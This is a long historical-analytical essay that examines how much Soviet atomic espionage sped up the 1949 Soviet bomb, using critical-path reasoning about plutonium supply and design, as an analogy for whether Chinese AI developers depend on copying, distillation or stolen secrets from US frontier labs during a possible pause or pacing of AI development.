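# Soviet atomic espionage and the Chinese bomb as analogies for AI catch-up

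## The question and the background it needs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later, on 29 August 1949, working from American designs supplied by spies inside the US programme. China's main helper was the Soviet Union, which was holding back assistance by 1959 and had withdrawn its last nuclear advisers by August 1960. China still tested a bomb about four years later, on 16 October 1964, and became the fifth nuclear power.

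Both cases are more complicated than that. The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Soviet scientists had begun working out the physics in the middle of the war. China also had a good deal of help before 1960. Shen and Xia, in *Between Aid and Restriction*, judge that Soviet assistance had already helped China set up a comprehensive nuclear industry, so the withdrawal of that assistance hurt the programme but came far too late to stop it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) describes the Chinese project as "mostly independent" but also credits Soviet support and Western sources with a large contribution.

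The two four-year spans also start from different points. The Soviet figure is a catch-up time, the interval between the leader's first success and the follower's. China's catch-up time was nineteen years, but the People's Republic did not exist for the first four of them. Programme time, which runs from a state's decision to build a bomb to its first test, is a better measure of how hard the work was. The Americans took three and a half years by Gordin's count, and no country since has done it faster. This seems odd at first, because every programme begun after 1945 started with the knowledge that a bomb could work, which the Americans had to discover.

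A similar question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the most capable systems, and the best Chinese ones trail them by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The question is whether a rival in that position needs the leader's secrets (information the leader tries to withhold, such as a design, a process or a plant layout) or whether the demonstration effect is enough. The demonstration effect is what a follower gains from knowing that something works, without being told how.

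The answer affects what would happen in a pause, a deliberate halt by leading developers to the training of more capable models. If Chinese companies advance mostly by taking or copying American work, they would have nothing new to take during a pause and would stall somewhere near the last American model. If they need only a demonstration that something can be done, and have the people and machines to do the rest, they could catch up and move ahead. But a demonstration covers only what somebody has already done, so beyond the last American model they would have to find out at their own expense whether the next step works.

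Leading AI developers have begun to ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026), covering an appeal by AI companies for government-backed rules, described a "long held belief" that a pause would give China an advantage. Two months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability, but insisted that this does not mean halting training. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to put AI to use. Pacing is milder than a pause but raises the same worry about rivals. On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown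 part, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, copying, espionage and returning researchers. Historians of the Soviet and Chinese bombs have had to attempt much the same division.

### What a bomb programme has to do

A state that wants a bomb has to find uranium, turn it into fissile material, design a weapon around that material and test it.

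The scarce ingredient in a nuclear bomb is fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. When a nucleus of either splits, it releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and this chain reaction can run fast enough to explode. Natural uranium will not explode this way because less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the variety (or isotope) that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share by separating uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, which is difficult because the two are chemically almost identical. Plutonium is made in a nuclear reactor, where some of the uranium fuel turns into it. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the remaining fuel.

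Both routes were expensive and unproven when the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, began work on them, and it pursued both. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes how the project developed three enrichment technologies at once at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and built large reactors for plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Even so, it did not have enough material for the first bombs until the middle of 1945. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* article puts the total cost at nearly $2 billion, over 80 per cent of it spent on the plants that made fissile material. Those plants largely determined the project's critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. Speeding up a task outside that chain saves no time, so a stolen weapon drawing does little to bring forward the first bomb of a state that is still waiting for its plutonium.

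There were two basic bomb designs. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, combining two pieces that are too small to sustain a chain reaction into one that is large enough. An implosion bomb uses conventional explosives to squeeze plutonium from all sides until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction.

The Americans turned to implosion because scientists at Los Alamos, the project's design laboratory in New Mexico, found in 1944 that the gun method would not work with plutonium. They were unsure enough about implosion to want a full test, which took place in July 1945 and is known as Trinity. They did not test the gun-type bomb before the attack on Hiroshima. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis (2013) attributes this to a shortage of uranium-235, as the United States could not have produced enough for another gun-type bomb before January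 1946.

People at the time disagreed about which of these tasks was the real secret. The physicists thought it was the physics, which in Gordin's view was not especially hard. General Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it was the industrial plant and the logistics. The budget supports Groves's view, and so does the Soviet experience, since Gordin lists the uranium shortage and run-down heavy industry among the things that most slowed the Soviet project. Dennis's list of prerequisites includes physicists and chemists, but also processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions able to manage very large construction projects.

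### Four terms from AI

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given date. The date matters because the frontier moves, which makes the bomb an awkward comparison in one respect. A country plainly catches up, in at least one sense, on the day of its first nuclear test, but AI has no equivalent day. Even for the bomb, Gordin complains that American forecasters in the 1940s were vague about whether they were predicting a working reactor, a first test or a sizable stockpile. A figure such as "several months behind" in AI is at least as ambiguous.

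The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run it. American companies guard the weights of their best models, but some developers give theirs away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, for anyone to use.

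Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer prompts an existing model and uses its responses as training data, as Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee. The developer never needs that model's weights, which is why the think tank CNAS (2026) warns that distillation gets round the defences American companies have built against theft.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which developers link together in the hundreds of thousands. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of a frontier model. It is the closest thing in AI to fissile material because it is physical, expensive and hard for a country that is behind to produce domestically. The analogy is imperfect because a bomb uses up its plutonium, while the same chips can train many models.

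### Five things a follower may lack

"Catching up" can mean overcoming any of several shortages, and the leader has more control over some than others. Using an invention in public reveals that it works, even if the leader hides everything else about it.

**Knowledge that it works.** At first, even the Americans did not know whether an atomic bomb was possible. According to Dennis, the armed services initially had almost no interest in a fission weapon, and only the third successive National Academy of Sciences committee stated that a bomb was feasible within a reasonable time. The first chain reaction came only in December 1942. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed every other government that a bomb worked, so they did not have to establish this themselves. In AI, the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, showed competitors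 that training a model to do this is worthwhile.

**The general outline.** A follower may know that a thing works and still not know which approach to take. Days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official history, the Smyth Report, which described the project's main lines of work. Dennis notes that it covered the uranium bomb at length but included little about the plutonium one. AI companies have also published outlines of their work. The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models, and scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data that go into it. Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that both came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute. When such knowledge spreads, poorer laboratories can stay in the competition without paying for the research that produced it.

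**Specific designs** are secrets in the ordinary sense. The Soviet Union obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, but then had to create an entire nuclear industry before it could build one. The closest match in AI is an unpublished training method, one of the "algorithmic secrets" that Parrack lists among the things a rival might copy. Weights fit the comparison badly because someone who steals them has a working model, as if Fuchs had handed over a finished bomb instead of a description. But weights don't contain the training method, so a thief who wants a better model still has to know how to train it.

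**Tacit knowledge** is skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which anyone can store and copy in words or symbols. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, its designers had all the explicit knowledge that Los Alamos possessed, but their first two tests failed. One explosion did not bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis tells the story to show how little documents can do alone, though the designers were also trying out unfamiliar materials and techniques, which might have failed in experienced hands too.

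Pakistan may be the better example. If the news reports that Dennis cites are right, China gave it bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this sped up its programme very little because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but that the lack of it will probably not stop a determined state. The surest way to move such knowledge is to move people, so it makes sense to count returnees, as tilmanr and Schaeffer do, among the ways in which American know-how reaches Chinese AI companies.

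A follower can have all the necessary knowledge and still lack the material means to use it. At the end of the war, a trust under Groves's control held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and Gordin says that this significantly hampered the Soviet project. The hold did not last, because governments went looking for uranium and found it reasonably plentiful. Chinese AI companies are short of compute. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that, of three critical resources (energy, talent and compute), China meaningfully lagged only in compute, and Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one.

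A follower that is short of one of these things can sometimes make up for it with another. Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, says Chinese laboratories work harder than American ones at getting more out of each chip, largely out of necessity. They also use distillation, which Chan describes as another way of improving a model when compute is scarce.

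## The Soviet bomb and what the spies supplied

In August 1945 the Soviet Union had excellent nuclear physicists and sketches of the American plutonium bomb, but almost no uranium. Four years later it tested a copy of that bomb. How much the sketches contributed depends on what Soviet scientists had worked out before receiving them, how the project used them, and what the country still had to mine or build.

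### Physics before the war

Most of the project's leading scientists came from Leningrad, especially from the Physico-Technical Institute. Its director, Abram Ioffe, set up a department of nuclear physics in 1932, and within a year Igor Kurchatov, the future head of the bomb project, was running it. The Leningrad physicists had good equipment. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), another institute in the city built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments.

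Physicists in Leningrad began studying fission soon after its discovery in Germany at the end of 1938. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak found that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, a process called spontaneous fission. Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a chain reaction. In 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, but the war came before they could publish.

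Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had reached a similar result the year before. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that both pairs had built on a paper Peierls had published in an ordinary scientific journal. Peierls later admitted he had wondered whether to publish it.

The pre-war research did not amount to a weapons programme. Most Soviet physicists thought practical uses of atomic energy were fifteen or twenty years away. A few proposed work on a bomb in 1940, but officials practically ignored them. A. M. Petrosyants, a veteran of the project, claimed in 1995 that the country could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years if Germany had not invaded. Shamberg, who admires the pre-war research, calls this far from reality. It is hard to disagree, since the country had no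 uranium industry and no plans to fund one.

### Early warnings from London

The German invasion of June 1941 stopped Soviet fission research for more than a year. Kurchatov left to work on protecting warships from magnetic mines. Western scientists had by then stopped publishing on fission to protect their research. Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals no longer printed papers on the subject, concluded that these countries were working on a weapon, and eventually wrote to Stalin about it. An intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, drew the same conclusion and asked agents abroad to find the laboratories.

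Agents in London soon obtained much better information, the July 1941 report of a committee of British physicists known as MAUD. It concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. The report persuaded Churchill to go ahead and helped persuade Roosevelt. By October a copy had reached Moscow from the Cambridge Five, a group of well-placed Englishmen who spied for the Soviet Union. Holloway names John Cairncross as the source, while Shamberg credits Donald Maclean with an earlier message about the British plans.

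Moscow did not act on the intelligence. The German army was approaching the city, and a bomb that might exist in three years was not urgent. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap because the material from the Cambridge spies seemed too good to be true.

Stalin finally ordered a study of the uranium bomb on 28 September 1942. Kurchatov took charge of it and of a new Moscow institute called Laboratory No. 2. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, list what he had to start with, including 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments. They write on behalf of the institute that grew out of the laboratory and have every reason to stress its humble beginnings, but other evidence agrees with them. In April 1943 Kurchatov (1943) had to ask for help in getting a single physicist out of the army,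 which kept him until December 1945. A year after that request, the laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists.

In September 1944 Kurchatov complained to Beria that other countries had gathered scientists and engineers on an unprecedented scale, while the Soviet effort was still "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took over the project that December, and it sped up somewhat. Even so, in May 1945 the two men requested only about 400 more people for the laboratory.

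By then Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project. Agents had told them to expect a test around 10 July 1945, and it took place on 16 July. Even so, Holloway thinks Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise. After nearly four years of good intelligence, the Soviet project was still only a small research laboratory.

### From Hiroshima to the first test

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the country's first priority. It created a Special Committee under Beria, which could give orders to any ministry, and a directorate to build and run the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the western part of the country.

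Kurchatov had decided early to concentrate on plutonium. An experimental reactor in Moscow sustained a chain reaction on 25 December 1946, the first in Europe. A much larger reactor in the Urals, built to make plutonium, reached full capacity in June 1948. A plant to separate the plutonium followed in December, and another to turn it into metal in February 1949. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, the project had enough plutonium for one bomb by mid-1949. It tested that bomb on 29 August, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

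The test came so soon after the plutonium was ready that the plutonium plants must have determined when it happened, much as they had in the United States. The plants were also late. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that the project would miss that date. American officials were astonished at how fast the Soviet Union had been, even though the bomb was well behind the Soviet leadership's schedule.

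### The spies and what each of them gave

The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The most valuable part came from Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and went to the United States with a team of British scientists.

In New York in 1944, Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's damage assessment for the US Congress, stresses the value of this information. Gaseous diffusion turned out to be far superior to the other two enrichment methods the Americans had pursued at the same time. Fuchs had full access to it, so the Soviet Union could in principle skip the others. But as Holloway points out, Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until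 1951. The diffusion papers therefore cannot have done much for the 1949 bomb, whatever they did for later weapons.

Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos, where he worked from August 1944, mattered more. In them he explained that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission too readily for a gun-type bomb, which had forced the Americans to turn to implosion. Flerov and Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium, but Soviet physicists had no plutonium to study, and Holloway judged that the finding was completely new to them. A country that learned this only after building its reactors could have lost much time on the wrong design.

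Fuchs also described the implosion bomb. Higgins, who interviewed Khariton in Moscow, writes in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that detailed sketches began to arrive shortly before the American test. *The Soviet Program Takes Root* dates a full plan of the bomb, addressed to Beria, to October 1945. Fuchs passed on American production rates too, so the Soviet leadership could tell that the United States had very few bombs. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, gives the totals as nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

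Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate who worked on the plutonium bomb as a junior physicist, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1944, at age 19. He gave Moscow a second description of the implosion bomb and some information on enrichment. The public learned of this only in 1995, when the US government released the Venona cables, wartime Soviet messages that its codebreakers had deciphered. In the early 1990s, retired KGB officers had written about a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus", whose biography did not fit Hall. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, conclude that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, which is a reason to treat such memoirs with care.

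David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos who worked on moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. He handed over sketches of the moulds and a rough diagram of the whole weapon. The Joint Committee thought these might have filled in mechanical details that a theorist like Fuchs would not have known.

The physicist Allan Nunn May worked in Canada on the Anglo-Canadian part of the project and had visited the Chicago laboratory that helped develop the plutonium reactors. He gave a Soviet officer tiny samples of enriched uranium and wrote a report on everything he knew about the project. The samples caused a sensation in the newspapers, but the Joint Committee judged the report far more useful. The engineer Russell McNutt supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant.

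The committee ranked another physicist, Bruno Pontecorvo, second only to Fuchs. It had no proof that Pontecorvo was a spy but assumed he was, because he had worked on reactors in Canada and defected in 1950, a year after the Soviet test.

Two more names became public much later. George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence, worked at Oak Ridge and at another project site in Dayton, Ohio. Few people had heard of him until 2007, when President Putin awarded him a posthumous medal. Oscar Seborer, an army engineer at Los Alamos, remained unknown until Klehr and Haynes found him in FBI files. Their main evidence is a 1955 conversation in which a communist lawyer told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb".

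Some press coverage then gave Seborer a crucial role in the Soviet success. Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, disagrees in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*. Carr found in the laboratory's classified records that Seborer had helped develop the bomb's firing circuits and had only a limited view of the rest. That shows what Seborer could have given away, but nobody has yet published a document showing what he did. Fuchs, who had helped develop the implosion bomb, knew far more.

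### How Kurchatov used the material

In the autumn of 1942, Soviet intelligence first showed Kurchatov its files, including a Russian translation of the MAUD report. He wrote back that very good physicists had clearly produced the report and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

In 1943 Kurchatov told Mikhail Pervukhin, the official who supervised the project day to day, that the intelligence had allowed him "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". In September 1944 he reported spending a month on a first study of 3,000 new pages. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York station that Fuchs's latest report was of great value and asked for more details, including what kind of fission the bomb used.

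Very few people could see the intelligence. Kurchatov kept the papers in his desk and shared some of them with Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, but most of the physicists did not know they existed. He used them by suggesting promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, which his colleagues then carried out. They came to admire his scientific intuition, and some believed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems. Even Khariton did not know who the source was, and first heard of Fuchs when the British arrested him in 1950.

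Those who did see the material checked it. Khariton told Higgins that the sketches came without all the calculations behind them, so he and his colleagues had to "do all the sums ourselves, to make sure it was not disinformation". Such checking takes competent physicists and much of their time, but it is easier than discovery because they know what the result should be and which questions are worth asking.

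This arrangement probably explains some of the bitterness in the later argument over credit. In the 1990s, when retired KGB officers began to boast about their part, Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the idea that spies and not physicists had made the bomb. The Russian intelligence service largely agreed. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, a senior official insists that the physicists did most of the work. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, disagrees, and says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage helped the scientists far more than they were willing to admit. But most of them could not have admitted it, because they had believed that the ideas were Kurchatov's or their own.

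### The decision to copy

By the summer of 1945 Khariton and a few colleagues were already working on their own bomb design, and they did not want to abandon it for an American one. But after the explosions in New Mexico and Japan showed that the American bomb worked, the project decided to copy it first and return to its own design afterwards. Relations with the United States were getting worse, and Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible.

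Peter Kapitsa, the most eminent physicist on the Special Committee, objected in a November 1945 letter to Stalin that the project was merely trying everything the Americans had done, and that the American way was long and expensive. He also complained that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa had left the committee by the end of the year and lost his institute in 1946. His objection to the expense had some merit, since the second Soviet design, tested in 1951, was much smaller than the American bomb and, Khariton said, twice as powerful.

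Copying was safer for the people involved, however. Khariton told Higgins that he and his colleagues dreaded what would happen to them if the first test failed, and suspected that a hidden team was ready to replace them. According to a later story, Beria drew up a list of punishments in case the test failed, then used it to award medals, giving the highest honour to those he had marked for execution. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

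Beria could not judge the physics and did not trust the physicists. When one of them showed him some of the first plutonium, he asked how he could know it was plutonium. After the Soviet test, he drove to a physicist who had watched an American test in the Pacific in 1946 and asked whether the two had looked the same.

Fuchs and Hall had separately supplied the same design, which made it easier to trust. The American tests had proved that an implosion bomb worked, but not that the papers in Moscow described that bomb. A single source might have been mistaken or under American control. Having two sources who agreed, and whose figures held up when Soviet physicists recalculated them, made deception much less likely. Khariton thought the stolen plans had brought the Soviet test forward by two or three years, though other estimates differ.

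### The Smyth Report

The American government published the Smyth Report, a book about the bomb project, on 11 August 1945, while Kurchatov was keeping documents about the same project locked in his desk. Officials felt that citizens of a democracy ought to know about the bomb. They also hoped that one approved account would make clear what former employees of the project could and could not discuss. General Groves supported publication because he feared uncontrolled leaks more than a controlled release.

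Groves believed the valuable secrets were the technical details, which the report left out. His critics replied that a general outline could save a rival a lot of time. Gordin thinks the critics were closer to the truth. The report showed how large the effort had been and which enrichment methods had worked, and its omissions suggested which had not. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers they were drafting into the project.

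Hardly anyone had permission to read the stolen papers, whereas an engineer at a plant in the Urals could study the Smyth Report openly. But the report said little about the plutonium bomb, which Fuchs and Hall had described in detail. The Soviet project had both sources, so it is difficult to say how far it would have got with either one alone.

### Uranium, industry and labour

The Soviet project also needed uranium, which these documents could not supply. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Groves's trust had secured nearly all the uranium then known, and Soviet geologists had barely looked for more. The Soviet Union had some deposits in Central Asia, but in April 1945 the mines there had only 565 workers, and donkeys and the occasional camel carried the ore down mountain paths.

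The first relief came from Germany, where Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went in May 1945 with a team of specialists and tracked down about 100 tons of uranium compounds. Most of the metal for the experimental reactor in Moscow had to come from this find. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find had saved a year on that reactor. The Americans, who were after the same material, removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was due to pass to Soviet control, and bombed a plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal.

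The uranium shortage eased after 1946, when Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of East Germany. Most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

The shortage made the stolen plutonium design more valuable. Gordin explains that the Soviet Union's poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, but that extracting enough uranium-235 from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The Americans had tried to keep both uranium and knowledge of the bomb from the Soviets, and restricting the uranium became less effective once the knowledge leaked.

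Another obstacle was that Soviet industry had never made the extremely pure uranium metal and graphite that reactors need. To produce the graphite, a Moscow electrode factory had to replace all its equipment. About 200 German specialists helped at first, and around 300 by the end of 1948. Beria's officials kept them away from weapon design, but the chemist Nikolaus Riehl did so much to establish uranium metal production that he received the Soviet Union's highest civilian honour. Riehl had made the metal for Germany during the war and brought practical experience that a spy's report could not have conveyed as well.

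The project also needed a huge workforce. Official figures cited by Holloway show that more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way in 1951. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. In 1950 the CIA had guessed that the project involved up to 460,000 people. Many of the builders were prisoners from Beria's labour camps, who also did the hardest and most dangerous jobs. Shamberg writes that the project's free employees knew they could easily end up in the camps themselves.

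## Estimates of the time espionage saved

Most published estimates are that espionage brought the first Soviet bomb test forward by one to three years. Michael Gordin has suggested that it may have saved no time at all. Nobody can measure the time saved, because there was no identical Soviet project without spies to compare against. The reasoning behind each estimate therefore matters more than how many estimates agree, especially since some people may have taken their number from others.

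The time saved is the difference between when a programme succeeded and when it would have succeeded without the help. The Soviet programme succeeded on 29 August 1949. The other date is counterfactual, so a historian has to estimate it by supposing that the programme had no such help and that everything else stayed the same.

How much time espionage saved depends on which sources of information one assumes the Soviet Union lacked, and on whether one measures to the first test or to a large arsenal. Without Fuchs, it would still have had Hall's description of the bomb, and even without any spies it would have had the Smyth Report, captured German uranium and the proof from Hiroshima that a bomb could work. Stolen papers on uranium enrichment did little for the 1949 test. But enriched uranium later allowed the country to increase its arsenal several times over, according to Chernyshev (2025),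 of the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov. Espionage could therefore have saved more time on the arsenal than on the first test.

Even the participants' own estimates survive in different versions. Khariton told Holloway that Kurchatov had said the German uranium saved a year on the first reactor, while Chernyshev quotes the same remark as "several years".

### American officials in 1950 and 1951

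Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme, gave one of the earliest estimates in November 1950. He said in a magazine interview that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work on the bomb by between one and two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950).

Dean based his argument on how much Fuchs knew. Dean thought it unimportant that thousands of Americans had seen the size and shape of the bomb. But only about 150 people in the country would know how to make one, and Fuchs had known all about it. This explains why the loss was serious, but not why it saved the Soviet Union a year or two rather than six months or four years.

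The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published its damage assessment five months later, in April 1951. It estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and Nunn May had together saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The committee's staff wrote the study using only information they could publish. They reasoned that the Americans had solved a long series of problems at great expense, and that the spies had given the Soviet Union most of the results early on. For example, Soviet engineers could skip the two enrichment processes that had turned out to be inferior. The committee accepted that the Soviet Union could have broken the American monopoly unaided.

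This reasoning measures the effort the Americans had to make, not the time the Soviet Union saved. Skipping those processes saved money and freed engineers, but it could bring the first Soviet bomb forward only if enrichment was delaying it, and that bomb used plutonium. The committee's case was weaker on plutonium reactors, because it relied partly on Pontecorvo without proof that he had been a spy. The committee also left out Hall, whose spying was not yet public.

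The committee also claimed that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned from spies by the end of 1945, the American programme would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. This is the same figure the committee gave for the Soviet Union, but the two countries would have gained different things from the secrets. Early in the war, the Americans did not know whether a bomb was possible, and would have learned from the papers that it was. The Soviet Union learned this from Hiroshima. American industry could also have used the technical information sooner than Soviet industry, which had to recover from the war. Given these differences, there is no obvious reason why the secrets should have saved both countries the same amount of time.

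Both estimates came from officials who had to explain why the American monopoly had ended so early. It suited them to treat the espionage as serious but as somebody else's failure. Fuchs had left Los Alamos before Dean's commission took over, and the committee stressed that it knew of no successful atomic espionage in the United States since the middle of 1946. Even so, neither estimate is excessive, though the two are probably not independent. The committee supervised Dean's commission, and its estimate of 18 months is the exact midpoint of his range.

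### Holloway, Khariton and the Russian laboratories

Writers have cited Holloway both for one to two years and for two to three. According to the summary of his book in Carnegie Quarterly, "the best estimates" were that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Subtracting 1949 from those years gives two to three years. Counting from the actual test in August 1949 gives a range of sixteen months, to the beginning of 1951, to forty months, to the end of 1952. Two to three years is the more natural reading, though sixteen months would also fit the summary. In a 2018 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway said only that the project would have gone more slowly without the intelligence.

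Holloway bases his estimate on the fact that Soviet physicists had made great progress on chain reactions by 1941, were advanced enough to make good use of the stolen material, and later developed a hydrogen bomb independently. This is good evidence that they would have succeeded without spies, but it does not point to any particular year. His phrase "the best estimates" suggests that he was partly reporting other people's estimates. One of those people may have been Khariton, whom he interviewed. Khariton's estimate of two or three years, counted from 1949, also gives 1951 or 1952.

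Khariton's estimate deserves more weight than most because he had a strong motive to give a low figure. In their dispute with the intelligence veterans, he and Smirnov defended the physicists' share of the credit. A companion article, *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), covers a lecture in which they pointed to Soviet nuclear research before 1941. Yet Khariton estimated that the stolen plans saved two or three years. That estimate is consistent with his defense of the physicists, because spies can bring a project forward by two years even when its scientists and engineers do nearly all the work.

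Later Russian accounts give lower figures. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, writing for the Kurchatov Institute, say that intelligence saved approximately a year and would have been useless without the calculations of Soviet physicists. An article on Libmonster, a Russian online library, puts the gain at no more than a year and attributes this view to "many competent scientists". It adds that Fuchs later claimed only to have helped the Soviet project avoid dead ends. Chernyshev gives no overall figure, but calls intelligence paramount up to 1945 and less important than the country's own efforts after that. Russian laboratories have an interest in a low estimate, as former spies do in a high one. None of these accounts shows how the one-year figure was reached.

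### Plutonium, design and the critical path

A better way to judge the estimates is to ask which task held up the bomb. A first test needs both fissile material and a working design, and different teams can prepare the two at the same time. The test can take place only when the slower of them is ready:

*date of test = the later of (plutonium ready, design ready)*

The time saved is how much later this date would have been without espionage. In the real project, the plutonium was ready in mid-1949, and the copied design was ready by then. The table gives invented dates for the project without espionage under four assumptions. It ignores the few weeks needed to assemble the bomb.

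| Assumption about the project without spies | Plutonium ready | Design ready | Earliest test | Time saved by spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet design finished in good time | mid-1949 | early 1949 | mid-1949 | none |
| Soviet design takes longer | mid-1949 | mid-1951 | mid-1951 | two years |
| Reactors take longer | mid-1950 | early 1949 | mid-1950 | one year |
| Both take longer | mid-1950 | mid-1951 | mid-1951 | two years |

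If the plutonium arrives in mid-1949 regardless, a design stolen in 1945 saves time only if the Soviet design would have been finished after the plutonium arrived. Otherwise, either design would have had to wait for the plutonium. Espionage could still have saved time by speeding up the reactors. In the last row, a one-year delay and a two-year delay produce a total delay of two years, not three, because they run at the same time. So it makes no sense to add up the time each spy is supposed to have saved.

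The Russian sources agree closely on when the plutonium became available. Chernyshev gives almost the same dates as Kovalchuk and colleagues for the production reactor, which reached full capacity in June 1948, and for the plants that processed its plutonium. The metal plant made the bomb's plutonium parts in August 1949, the month of the test. Holloway recalls that the first reactor had to close for a year, which is difficult to fit into this schedule, although a stoppage of a few months would fit.

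A comparison with the Manhattan Project also suggests that the supply of plutonium, not the bomb's design, set the date of the actual Soviet test. The Americans took just over 31 months from their first chain reaction to their first test, and the Soviet Union took just over 32. The Americans had to develop the implosion bomb during those months, whereas the Soviet project had a description of it from the start and was still no faster. The Soviet project had to work in a ruined economy and had one production reactor, where the Americans had three by the time of their test, but these handicaps affected the supply of plutonium, which a description of the bomb could not increase.

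None of this shows when a Soviet design would have been ready. Fuchs told Soviet physicists that a gun-type bomb does not work with plutonium, and much depends on when they would have found this out without him. They would have needed plutonium to study, and according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, in December 1947 a Moscow laboratory gave Kurchatov a few micrograms for physical measurements. The Americans tested an implosion bomb about a year after discovering the problem.

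If Soviet physicists had discovered it in December 1947 and then worked at the American pace, they would have had a design by the end of 1948, in time for the plutonium, and espionage would have saved no time. If they had needed two years, the test would have come at the end of 1949, only a few months later than it did. Three years would have delayed it until the end of 1950, about sixteen months later than it did. A slower pace than the American one seems likely, since Chernyshev counts only 36 researchers and 86 engineers and technicians at the weapons laboratory in 1947. Even with the stolen design, that laboratory set off more than 100 tons of explosives in experiments before the first test.

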